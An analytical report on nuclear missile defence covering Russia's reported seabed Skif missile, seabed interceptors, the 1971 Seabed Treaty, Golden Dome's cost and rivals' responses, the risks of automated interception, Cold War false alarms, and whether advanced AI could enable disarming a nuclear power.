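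### Reports of a Russian "Scythian"

On 21 May 2026, the German public broadcasters WDR and NDR reported on the Tagesschau news site that Russia was secretly working on nuclear missiles for the seabed, in a project called Scythian, or Skif in Russian. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026) summarises the findings. The missiles would wait several hundred metres down until someone activated them remotely. NATO believes the missile is a modified Sineva, which Russian submarines already carry, with a range of up to several thousand kilometres. Intelligence services have been watching the Zvezdochka, a 96-metre ship from the northern port of Severodvinsk that can handle heavy equipment on the open sea. A special submarine, the Sarov, may also be involved. NATO sources date the project to the late 1990s, according to Fakti.

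The main claims come from unnamed intelligence sources. The journalists spent months studying satellite images, Russian scientific databases and historical documents, but the accounts of their work mention no image of a launcher on the seabed. NATO and Russia's defence ministry declined to comment.

The only Russian official quoted is Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of the air and space forces, who said in 2017 that Skif missiles "which hide on the seabed" were part of Russia's arsenal. But he had not commanded the navy, and Russian leaders often present weapons years before they are ready. President Putin announced the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon in March 2018, for example, but eight years later it was not yet thought to be operational, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

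Poseidon also makes the ship's movements harder to interpret. The Zvezdochka and the Sarov have both supported Poseidon tests, according to Covert Shores' *Pr.20183 Akademik Aleksandrov connected to Poseidon/Skif project*, an article on a website about submarines. The article also mentions rumours from 2013 of a seabed version of that torpedo, possibly called Skif, so the name may have meant different things at different times. An analyst who saw the Zvezdochka carrying a large canister could therefore not easily tell which weapon was inside.

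Kristensen and colleagues list no seabed ballistic missile in their account of Russia's naval weapons as of March 2026. Their list is not limited to weapons in service, since it includes Poseidon. A Russian commentary on www1.ru (2025) had already called Skif an answer to Golden Dome. It describes a submarine dropping a sealed container that can sit for months before turning upright and launching. The idea was therefore public in Russia before the German report, but this explanation of Skif comes from one commentator.

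Russia has therefore probably worked on a seabed missile and may well have tested parts of one. The evidence that it has deployed any is weak. Fakti itself notes that the project may not have got beyond the design stage.

Russia would have reasons to want missile launchers on the seabed. Helge Adrians, a naval officer and guest researcher at the German institute SWP, told the broadcasters that seabed missiles would be hard to neutralise and would reduce the need for submarines and crews. Russia's newest missile submarines have taken about eight years on average from the start of construction to delivery, according to Kristensen and colleagues. However, Adrians warns that installing the launchers, powering them and exchanging data with them would be difficult. The military historian Matthias Uhl thinks such "superweapons" matter mostly for the fear and uncertainty they cause abroad.

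Skif would change little for missile defence. Once out of the water, it would fly like any other ballistic missile, and infrared satellites could detect its exhaust. The broadcasters say the launchers would be in Russian waters, so the missiles would come from a region that the United States already watches. The main difference would be that more of Russia's missiles might survive a first strike.

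### Interceptors under the sea

In the 1960s the US Navy studied, but never built, SABMIS, a missile defence system with interceptors on ships near the expected flight paths of enemy missiles. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Upward Falling Payloads, a project for capsules that would lie on the deep ocean floor for years and rise on command. The capsules were to carry equipment such as sensors or small drones, and DARPA expressly said that the project was not a weapons programme. A seabed interceptor would combine the two ideas, but nobody has fielded one.

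A capsule's ascent to the surface could use up all the time available for an interception in the boost phase. At 10 metres a second, the ascent takes 20 seconds from a depth of 200 metres and 100 seconds from 1,000 metres, which is longer than Emil Michael's 90-second scenario.

In the earlier example, the missile burns for 240 seconds. Satellites and software produce a usable track after 60 seconds, leaving 180 seconds of burn. Suppose the interceptor averages 3 km/s once it is out of the water.

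| Starting point | Ascent | Reach if the system fires at once | Reach after a 30-second human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's deck | none | 540 km | 450 km |
| 200 m down | 20 seconds | 480 km | 390 km |
| 1,000 m down | 100 seconds | 240 km | 150 km |
| 4,000 m down | 400 seconds | too late | too late |

A faster ascent requires much more buoyancy because drag grows with the square of the speed. A streamlined capsule two metres wide, with a drag coefficient of 0.15, would need roughly 2.5 tonnes of spare buoyancy to rise at 10 metres a second and about 10 tonnes to rise at 20.

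A better method would be to release the capsule before anyone decides to fire. Suppose a capsule at a depth of 1,000 metres starts rising when a satellite first detects the missile's exhaust, 30 seconds after launch, and surfaces at 130 seconds. The track is ready at 60 seconds, so an officer has 70 seconds to decide while the capsule rises. The interceptor then has 110 seconds to fly and can reach 330 km. A person would still decide whether to fire, although software would decide when to release the capsule.

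Satellite launches and missile tests would also bring capsules to the surface, where an enemy could see them, and a ship would have to put them back. Even with the longest reach in the table, the platforms would be useful mainly against a country such as North Korea, where no launch site is far from the sea. The large silo fields in western China and central Russia would be out of range.

The time lost to the ascent would matter much less for midcourse interception. In the earlier ground-based example, people had about 7 minutes to decide, and a 100-second ascent would still leave them more than 5. But an interceptor in an Alaskan silo doesn't have to rise to the surface before launch, and crews can maintain it. An Aegis ship can move its interceptors and has its own radar, which a capsule would lack. The seabed launcher's remaining advantages would be that it is hidden and might be cheap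 to keep in place for years.

### What hiding and moving would add

An attacker who does not know where the launchers are cannot destroy them first or plan a route around them. If they could be anywhere within 22 km of the shore along 1,000 km of coast, a robot that maps a strip of seabed 500 metres wide at 5 km an hour would need 8,800 hours, or about a year, to search the area once. In wartime, the robot would also have to survive in enemy waters.

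A plain capsule stays where its owner put it, so a long search may find it. A ship could move it, or engineers could build the launcher into an unmanned submarine or a vehicle that crawls along the seabed. The vehicle could then move into an area already searched. But moving makes noise, uses stored energy and makes aiming harder. A ballistic missile's computer has to know where the flight began, and an error of one kilometre in that position can make the missile miss by a similar distance. An interceptor can correct more of this error in flight than a ballistic missile can, if it receives good tracking data.

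Offensive launchers on the seabed near an enemy's coast could also reduce warning time. Submarines can already cut it to a few minutes, but other navies may detect an approaching submarine and treat it as a sign of danger. A capsule that a ship had laid years earlier would give no such sign.

It could also be hard to tell who had fired. A satellite can locate where a missile left the water, but not who put the launcher there. In Russian coastal waters the owner would be fairly obvious. In the open ocean, investigators might need debris, intelligence or the missile's radio signals to identify the owner. A seabed interceptor could also look like a submarine's nuclear missile, because it would be a large rocket rising from an empty sea. The defender could announce the general areas where its interceptors were placed, but would lose some secrecy.

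### Orders through water, and faults without a crew

Salt water absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. The amplitude of a signal falls to about 37% over each 250/√*f* metres, where *f* is its frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, a frequency that navies use to reach submarines near the surface, that distance is about 1.8 metres, so nothing useful reaches a launcher 200 metres down. At 76 hertz, which the US Navy once used for deeper submarines, it is about 29 metres, so about a thousandth of the amplitude remains at 200 metres and practically none at 1,000. Sending a few letters at such low frequencies also takes minutes and requires antennas tens of kilometres long.

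Sound carries much further underwater than radio, which is why Orca's designers chose sonar. But it travels at only about 1.5 km a second, so an order from 100 km away takes about 67 seconds to arrive. An enemy might also jam or imitate the signal. A cable carries orders almost instantly, but an enemy could follow it to the launcher, and a ship's anchor can cut it. A floating antenna makes radio possible, but the enemy could find it. Covert Shores' *Poseidon Torpedo* lists a secure way to receive launch orders among the requirements of a seabed weapon, and notes that laying the weapon from a surface ship could reveal where the weapon is.

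A slow communications link is acceptable for a retaliatory missile, provided an order eventually gets through. An owner who fears that an attack will destroy the link has to decide what the launcher should do if contact is lost. Holding fire is safest, but an enemy could then disable the whole force by cutting its communications. If the launcher instead fires when a regular signal stops, a broken cable could start a nuclear war, because no crew would be there to notice that the supposed attack was only a fault.

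An interceptor on the seabed should never be programmed to fire when it receives no messages, because it cannot detect a missile in the sky and would have no target. It needs a prompt order and fresh tracking data. The CAPTOR mine needed no communications link because it could detect its targets by sound. For an interceptor, only the order to rise has to pass through the water. Once the capsule surfaced, it could receive the target's position by radio, and an officer could still withhold permission to fire. If permission did not arrive in time, the interceptor should stay in its capsule.

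Faults could build up unnoticed during the wait. In a capsule that ran for six months without restarting, the Patriot clock error from Dhahran would reach about 15 seconds. Automatic restarts would fix that fault, but only if someone had anticipated it. If each capsule had a 2% chance every month of developing a hidden fault, about 78% would still work after a year and 62% after two. The owner could run remote tests, but the replies might reveal where the capsules were, a risk recognised in the 1980 study. Extra capsules would make up for these losses, but not if a single cause disabled many capsules at once.

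### The 1971 Seabed Treaty

The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) bans its parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed beyond a coastal zone 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) wide. The ban includes structures and launching installations "specifically designed" for such weapons. It does not bind the coastal state inside the zone, and it does not apply to any country beneath that state's territorial waters. A country may therefore put nuclear missiles on the seabed off its own coast, or let an ally do so.

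Scythian would be legal under this treaty if Russia kept it in those waters. The 1991 START treaty banned seabed launchers for ballistic missiles in coastal waters too, but it expired in 2009.

States can also dispute where the zone begins, because they disagree about which waters count as internal. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969) records American negotiators' fear that Moscow would exempt large areas along almost its entire coast. They wanted to measure from the low-water line everywhere. The final text instead refers to the rules of a 1958 convention and to international law, and does not change existing claims to coastal waters.

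Each party to the treaty may observe other parties' activities beyond the zone, as long as it does not interfere with them. If doubts remain, the countries must consult and cooperate on further steps, which may include an inspection. As a last step, they can take the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto. If nobody can identify the owner of an installation, the country that found it must ask the other parties, starting with those in the region, and may inspect it if their answers do not settle whose it is.

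None of this creates a general right to open a suspicious capsule. James Leonard, the American delegate, told a meeting in Geneva that the right to verify did not imply access to seabed installations (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting*, 1969). The Soviet Union had originally proposed opening all installations to inspection on a reciprocal basis, but the United States objected.

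American officials argued in public that violations would be easy to notice. A nuclear installation would be large and take a lot of visible work to build, and nobody would break the treaty for only one or two weapons, according to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. In private, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the country could not adequately detect violations, a view Ware (1969) forwarded in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. The Chiefs argued that the main difficulty was finding a device, and that a right to inspect it would not help with that. They also wanted to avoid pressure to disclose America's own underwater equipment, of which it had more than any other country.

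The Joint Chiefs' doubts look more convincing for a capsule that one ship could lower to the seabed. The Scythian reports suggest that intelligence services can notice a suspicious ship and still not know whether it has left anything behind. But a force large enough to matter would need many such trips, so the public argument had some basis.

### Submarines, crawlers and conventional interceptors

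The negotiators had to decide what counted as placing a weapon on the seabed. Leonard said that submarines were like any other ships and would not violate the treaty by anchoring to the bottom or resting on it. Nuclear mines anchored there would violate it.

Vehicles that crawl along the seabed were more contentious. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that the first American draft banned only fixed weapons, partly to keep the option of mobile ones. A briefing for Henry Kissinger, in the records of the U.S. Department of State (1969), predicted that the United States would probably give up this option in return for Soviet concessions. The Soviets then asked to remove the word "fixed". Another memo published by the U.S. Department of State warned not to expect much support for putting on record that "bottom crawlers"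 were allowed. American diplomats told allies they agreed to drop the word if submersibles counted as ships. If asked, they could add that this did not include vehicles able to move only in contact with the seabed.

The final text does not mention crawlers, but this history suggests that a nuclear-armed one would break the treaty beyond the coastal zone. A capsule that only floats upwards would too, because someone has placed it on the seabed. An unmanned submarine carrying the same missile is a harder case, because Leonard's statement covered vehicles that can navigate in the water above the seabed. The submarine's owner could claim that it was a ship, even if it rested in one place for months.

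The treaty does not cover conventional interceptors, including those that destroy their targets by collision. The Soviet draft would have banned every military use of the seabed, but the United States relied on listening equipment there to track submarines, so the two governments agreed to ban only weapons of mass destruction. In 1971 that ban would have covered the main interceptors for long-range missiles, because they carried nuclear warheads. Russia still has 68 such interceptors around Moscow, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and could not legally put them on the floor of the open ocean.

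That distinction would be hard to check under water. From outside, a capsule holding a conventional interceptor could look much like one holding a nuclear missile. The Joint Chiefs noted that existing law already allowed photographing and X-raying a device, and measuring its emissions, without taking it apart. But water absorbs radiation, so a detector would have to get very close. Leonard made clear that a launcher designed for nuclear weapons would remain illegal even if it could fire conventional ones. An outside inspection might not reveal what its designers had intended.

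Another agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, once ruled out such interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972, and in Article V they promised not to develop, test or deploy sea-based defences against strategic ballistic missiles, though defences against shorter-range missiles were still allowed. The ban covered conventional interceptors as well as nuclear ones, and it applied in coastal waters too. The United States withdrew in June 2002, and no arms-control treaty now specifically prevents it from putting conventional interceptors on the floor of the open ocean.

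## Does automated interception make nuclear war less likely or more likely?

Whether automated interception makes nuclear war more or less likely depends mostly on what kind of defence a country builds. A small system that protects leaders and leaves people several minutes to decide probably makes nuclear war slightly less likely. A large system in orbit that has to fire within seconds probably makes it more likely, mainly because of the steps rivals take to prepare for it, which they may take even if the defence never works.

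Nuclear powers refrain from attacking one another largely because each has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power gains by striking first or feels pressure to fire early in a crisis. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, single out one part of this, first-strike stability, which exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without significant fear of devastating retaliation. A missile defence can weaken an attacker's fear of retaliation because it may intercept the missiles fired in response.

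### A first strike against 300 warheads

Suppose country A has 60 interceptors and fires two at each incoming warhead. Each pair has an 80% chance of destroying its target. If country B fires 300 warheads, A can engage only 30. It destroys 24 of those on average, and the other 276 arrive.

Now suppose A attacks first and destroys 90% of B's warheads on the ground. B fires back with the 30 that survive. A can engage all of them and only 6 arrive, so a defence that was almost useless against a full attack stops most of the retaliation.

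| What B does | Warheads B fires | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fires everything before A's attack lands | 300 | 276 |
| Waits and loses 90%, when A has no defence | 30 | 30 |
| Waits and loses 90%, when A has the defence | 30 | 6 |
| Triples its arsenal to 900, then waits and loses 90% | 90 | 66 |

B may find this alarming even if A has no plan to attack. B could respond by building more weapons. Tripling its arsenal raises the number of warheads that arrive from 6 to 66, because A runs out of interceptors.

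The other remedy is to fire early. Without A's defence, B delivers 10 times as many warheads by firing before the attack lands as it does by waiting. The defence raises that ratio to 46. B therefore has a stronger reason to retaliate when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This policy, called launch on warning, would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

A's leaders would still have to be reckless to try this. Six warheads could kill millions of people, and the chance of stopping all 30 is only about one in 800. The outcome also depends on a first strike that nobody can rehearse. If it destroyed 80% of B's warheads instead of 90%, 60 would survive and 36 would arrive.

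Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write about AI and nuclear deterrence, explained on the podcast 80,000 Hours that specialists disagree about how much such differences matter. Most academic theorists think the prospect of losing a few cities deters a government about as well as the prospect of losing many. US policy has long taken the competing view that a country should try to limit the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. B can't be sure which view A's leaders will hold in a crisis, so it may prepare for the worse one. Geist and Lohn similarly argue that systems for tracking an enemy's launchers can be destabilising if rivals merely believe they work.

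### What a limited defence can prevent

The same 60 interceptors are much more useful against a single missile launched at A because of a technical fault or by a rogue officer. The defence has a four in five chance of destroying it, and if it succeeds, A's leaders don't have to decide whether to retaliate for a lost city.

A defence can also make it harder to kill a country's leaders in a surprise attack, which strategists call decapitation. Without a defence, one reliable missile might be enough. If each missile has only a 20% chance of getting through, an attacker needs 14 to be 95% confident that at least one will. A salvo of 14 is harder to prepare in secret and harder to mistake for an accident. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America*, by Kari Bingen, argues more generally that defences complicate an enemy's planning, force it to consider a larger attack, and give the defending country's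 leaders options short of a nuclear response. Bingen stresses that many missiles that can now reach the United States carry conventional warheads, and that a threat of nuclear retaliation against those may not be believable.

Panda (2026), in *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, proposes keeping most of these benefits while defending only a short list of targets, such as early-warning radars, national leaders, command posts and submarine ports. A president who expected these to survive would have less reason to order retaliation within minutes. Most cities would remain undefended, so B's 30 surviving warheads could still reach them, and B would have less reason to fear a first strike. The ABM Treaty allowed limited defences for much the same reason.

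Panda's plan has weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. Interceptors stationed close to a target have great difficulty hitting an intercontinental warhead, which arrives at more than 22 times the speed of sound, though they would do better against cruise missiles and gliders. Congress would also have to choose which power stations and refineries to leave undefended. A rival might suspect that the first few zones were the start of a larger shield, but the plan excludes orbital interceptors, which cannot protect a few chosen places without covering much of the country.

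### Golden Dome's aims and cost

Since 1999, US policy had been to defend the country against small attacks and to rely on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Misguided “Golden Dome” Gambit* (2025), President Trump's order of January 2025 called for the United States to defend against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", including, progressively, nuclear attacks on cities.

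On 17 September 2026, General Guetlein described a much narrower first stage. The Arms Control Association quotes him as giving priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". This priority is fairly close to what Panda recommends, and it is the part of the program that is easiest to justify. But orbital interceptors are still under development for later use, and a rival that takes ten years to build a new missile has to plan for both stages.

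The two best-known cost estimates cover different designs and periods, so the gap between them does not prove that either is wrong. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, put the cost of carrying out the whole order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO called its design "one illustrative approach", according to PBS News' *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over the next 10 years, for a design the Pentagon has mostly kept secret. He says outside estimates misunderstand his plans, but the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on them.

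More than half of the CBO's total is for interceptors in orbit. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each and estimated that developing, deploying and maintaining them for 20 years would cost about $720 billion. They would fly so low that air resistance would limit their service life to about five years. Replacing nearly 1,600 a year would cost about $34 billion annually, and replacements would account for roughly 70% of the $720 billion over 20 years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the CBO concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system and that some missiles would hit their targets.

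Strategists compare such costs using a cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of neutralising each additional enemy weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. The ratio for interceptors in orbit is very unfavourable to the defender, because most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Lamb (2026), in *The “Golden Dome”*, estimates that protecting the continental United States from one solid-fuel intercontinental missile would take 4,000 interceptors, and that protecting it from ten launched together would take 40,000. At the CBO's price per satellite, each extra missile in the salvo would cost the defender $88 billion. If the missile cost the attacker $200 million, the defender would be spending 440 times as much. The ratio improves for the defender if the missiles are launched from different places at different times, because the same interceptors can then cover several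 of them. Missiles that survived a first strike might well be launched this way, which gives Russia and China another reason to worry about an American attack backed by an American shield.

### How Russia and China have responded

In a joint statement quoted by Naked Capitalism's *Golden Dome Dangers* (2025), Russia and China said that Golden Dome, along with American offensive weapons, threatened strategic stability by "spurring an arms race and increasing conflict potential".

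Russia's best-known answer to American defences is Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo. Russian television showed a slide about it, supposedly by accident, in November 2015, when it was called Status-6. Geist and Lohn describe a drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km an hour, evade anti-submarine defences on its own and explode a nuclear warhead on the American coast. A 7,000 km journey at that speed takes almost three days, so Poseidon would be a poor weapon for a surprise attack, but Russia could use it to retaliate without having to get past missile defences. Because orders can hardly reach it under water, it would need considerable autonomy and would be hard to call back.

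In October 2025, President Putin announced successful tests of Poseidon, a torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can take long detours around radars. In *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, Facini and Stewart (2025) expect more such weapons if the United States builds interceptors in orbit, since those interceptors cannot stop weapons that stay in the atmosphere or under water. They worry that these weapons would leave less time to detect an attack and react than ordinary missiles do. That seems right for a stealthy cruise missile launched near the coast, but not for a torpedo that takes days to arrive.

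A simpler way to counter a missile defence is to add warheads. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, point out that Russia could now quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles. Lamb and Grego, who led the American Physical Society's study of missile defence, argue that rivals respond to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do today. China says it will not discuss limits until the United States and Russia reduce their stockpiles, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race*.

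Defenders of the program reply that Russia and China would be building these weapons anyway. Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, note that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, and that in the 1960s the Soviet Union was developing a system to deliver warheads from orbit. They doubt that either government wants a stable balance. They also argue that countermeasures are no reason to give up a useful technology, since Russia and China are trying to defeat American stealth aircraft too.

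They are right that Golden Dome did not cause Poseidon or most of China's expansion, because both came before it. But both came after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began to install interceptors against long-range missiles. In 2018 Putin gave that decision as his reason, though he may have had others. The comparison with stealth aircraft is weaker, because a rival that fears for its bombers does not usually respond by preparing to launch nuclear missiles within minutes.

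### What automation adds

All these arguments would apply even if people approved every shot. Automation adds further dangers, which are greatest for interceptors in orbit.

Lamb's timings show why. A Russian solid-fuel missile could reach Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds. Even an automatic defence probably could not fire until 45 seconds after launch, and it would usually need at least another 30 seconds to establish that the rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attack course. That leaves 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight. His figure of 4,000 interceptors allows for a 30-second assessment. The American Physical Society estimated that defending against a single North Korean missile, with almost automatic firing, would take at least 1,600. The two estimates may not cover quite the same area, but if the assessment time explained the whole difference, it would cost about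 $53 billion at the CBO's price per satellite, and any official looking for savings would be tempted to remove it.

A system without a pause for human review is more likely to fire at a satellite launch or a missile test. China and Russia together launch roughly 100 rockets into orbit a year. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, the software would shoot at a peaceful launch about once a decade. Advance notice of launches would help, but only if the system received it and the commander trusted it. An enemy could also launch cheap rockets on purpose, to make the defence waste its interceptors or reveal how it chooses targets.

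Another country might mistake an interceptor for an attack. A ground-based interceptor rises on a large rocket, and one fired from Alaska at a North Korean missile would fly roughly towards eastern Russia. American officials with several minutes to decide could telephone Moscow while they prepared to fire, but if the system fired automatically, they could explain only afterwards. Interceptors igniting over China might look like the start of an attack on its missiles or satellites.

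Automated systems on both sides could make such a mistake worse. Suppose China tests a missile and American software fires at it. Chinese software classifies this as the start of a war and disables the American satellites overhead. The American system can no longer monitor China's launch sites. Because this might also happen just before a nuclear attack, the system raises the alert level and prepares to fire at whatever is launched next. All this could happen within a few minutes. There is no public evidence that any two countries have systems connected in this way, and requiring a human to approve even one of these steps could stop the escalation. But a defender who has automated interception to save seconds will be reluctant to add that requirement.

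Rivals might also automate their retaliation. According to an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the United States and China have promised to keep nuclear decisions under tight human control, but Russia has been more ambiguous. It reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system that would pass on authority to retaliate if an attack cut off the leadership. In 2022, North Korea declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. According to the essay, Golden Dome might persuade worried rivals to automate retaliation further. North Korea made its declaration before Golden Dome was announced, so fear of an attack on the leadership may matter more than fear of interceptors.

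A final danger is that leaders will trust a defence that nobody has tested properly. In the example, A's president might believe that the defence destroys 99% of warheads when it destroys 80%. The president would then expect a 74% chance of stopping all 30 surviving warheads, when the true chance is about 0.1%, and might discover the error only after attacking. Lamb and Grego (2025), in *Golden Dome*, call misplaced faith in such systems dangerous. Automation may increase that faith because a polished display and a long series of successful simulations can make a weak defence look reliable.

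### Four false alarms

During the Cold War and shortly afterwards, early-warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack. In each case below, people waited or checked before doing anything irreversible.

| Date | Reported attack | Cause | Reason people doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | Data from a training scenario in the live warning system | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
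| 3 June 1980 | Two Soviet missiles, then 220 | A failed computer chip worth 46 cents | The numbers kept changing, and sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected from high clouds into a Soviet satellite's sensor | An attack with five missiles made no sense, and ground radars did not confirm it |
| 25 January 1995 | One missile, possibly from an American submarine | A Norwegian research rocket studying the northern lights | Its path led away from Russia |

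The delays lasted only minutes. In 1979, American officers took about six minutes to conclude that there was no attack. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false before he could be certain. In 1995, the warning reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase, although some specialists doubt that he came close to using it. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

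Software that required two independent sensors to agree would have rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and probably the one of 1983. The Norwegian case is harder because the rocket was real. The Russians needed either the message from Norway or a few more minutes of tracking to recognise it as harmless. A midcourse defence could have waited for both, but a defence that had to hit the rocket while its engines were burning would have had to act before the rocket's full path was clear.

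However, an automated interceptor would have done much less immediate harm in 1995 than automated retaliation. It would have destroyed a scientific rocket and caused a diplomatic crisis, whereas mistaken retaliation would have started a nuclear war. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, an interceptor would have had no target. A mistaken launch of one of Russia's nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow would be more dangerous, because it could cause a nuclear explosion.

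A limited defence might have made the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 safer. Officers who believed that five missiles were coming in 1983, or one in 1995, could have tried to intercept them instead of retaliating. They would then have had time to discover that there was no attack. This is the best argument for using interception to gain time, but a limited defence would not have helped in 1979, when the warning displays showed far more missiles than it could have stopped.

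Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how often the system fires by mistake and how often such a mistake leads to war. Suppose the chance that someone launches a missile at a city by accident is one in 1,000 per decade, and the city's destruction would lead to nuclear war half the time. A defence that stops 80% of such missiles lowers the risk of war by one in 2,500 per decade. If it also fires at one harmless rocket per decade, it raises the overall risk of war when more than one in 2,500 of those mistakes leads to war. If it makes only one mistake a century, that threshold is one in 250.

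Nobody knows the real numbers, and this calculation leaves out deterrence. But it shows why it isn't enough to reply that a mistaken interception does little harm. A mistaken interception may be far less likely to start a war than a mistaken retaliation, but an automatic system that scans the whole world every day has many more chances to fire by mistake. A ground-based system can give most of the protection against accidents and still leave people several minutes to check, so for that purpose automatic firing from orbit adds a good deal of risk for a fairly small benefit.

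### Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear power?

The example so far assumes that A can destroy 90% of B's warheads and shoot down most of the rest. AI might help with both. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways a country could escape retaliation. It could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications that carry the order to launch them, or intercept the missiles that survive. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable enough for a leader to risk a nuclear war on it.

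Submarines are the main obstacle to destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. They are quiet, they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, but the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Winter-Levy says a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. If A missed one such submarine, its 60 interceptors would destroy 24 of the warheads and the other 176 would get through. Trucks carrying missiles are easier to find, but their owners can hide them under nets or in tunnels and build decoys.

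AI could also improve missile defence by distinguishing warheads from decoys or helping engineers design lighter interceptors. But rivals can hide their best decoys and add misleading features to tests they know others are watching. Winter-Levy adds that even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks this underrates AI's effect on costs. He argues that disarming a rival has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. These systems would not all have to work perfectly, because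 a stronger defence allows a less thorough first strike. In the example, if A had no defence, it would have to destroy 98% of B's warheads to limit retaliation to six warheads, but with a defence it would have to destroy only 90%.

Pimpale illustrates the change with an interceptor that costs $10 million and a missile that costs $1 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the defender could afford to build more interceptors than the attacker builds missiles. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. The defender would still need more than one interceptor per warhead, plus enough for the decoys. For interceptors in orbit, a tenfold saving would reduce the earlier 440:1 ratio only to 44:1.

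Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold saving comes from two rocket companies. Research and development account for 28% to 48% of their spending, administration for 21% or 22%, and production and operations for the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI made everything except production and operations free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut production and operations costs by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that some of this is possible, because production includes a lot of office work, and components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, a device that a satellite uses to find its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Costs could therefore fall a long way, but his figures do not show that they will fall tenfold.

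His argument also depends on the rival falling behind in AI. An attacker with equally good AI could make cheaper missiles and better decoys. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia has many more warheads than China but little ability to compete in AI, so it may be worse off in the long run. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable.

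Rivals would also have time to adapt. They would notice the launch of thousands of interceptors, and they could put more warheads on existing missiles much faster than anyone could build a constellation. But rivals can be slow to adapt. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. The United States never came close to being able to destroy them all, but its advantage lasted for years. If AI progress is very fast, a rival might have no time to catch up before the other side could exploit such an advantage.

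Software improvements are especially hard for other countries to notice. Winter-Levy makes this point about analysing intelligence, and it also applies to the 44 interceptors of the ground-based midcourse system. Suppose 30 warheads survive a first strike, each with nine convincing decoys, and each interceptor has a 57% chance of destroying its target. If the system fired at random, it would destroy two or three warheads. With software that could recognise every warhead, it would destroy about 20, without any new interceptors for another country to see. As far as anyone outside the program knows, no such software exists, but a country with few surviving warheads could not rule it out and might prepare for it.

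Some of those preparations could be more dangerous than the defence. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think nuclear arsenals may prove quite resistant to advanced AI, partly because the weapons are old and simple. They worry more about what frightened governments would do to protect their arsenals. A government might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels it at regular intervals. Either measure would preserve its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack but make an accidental war more likely.

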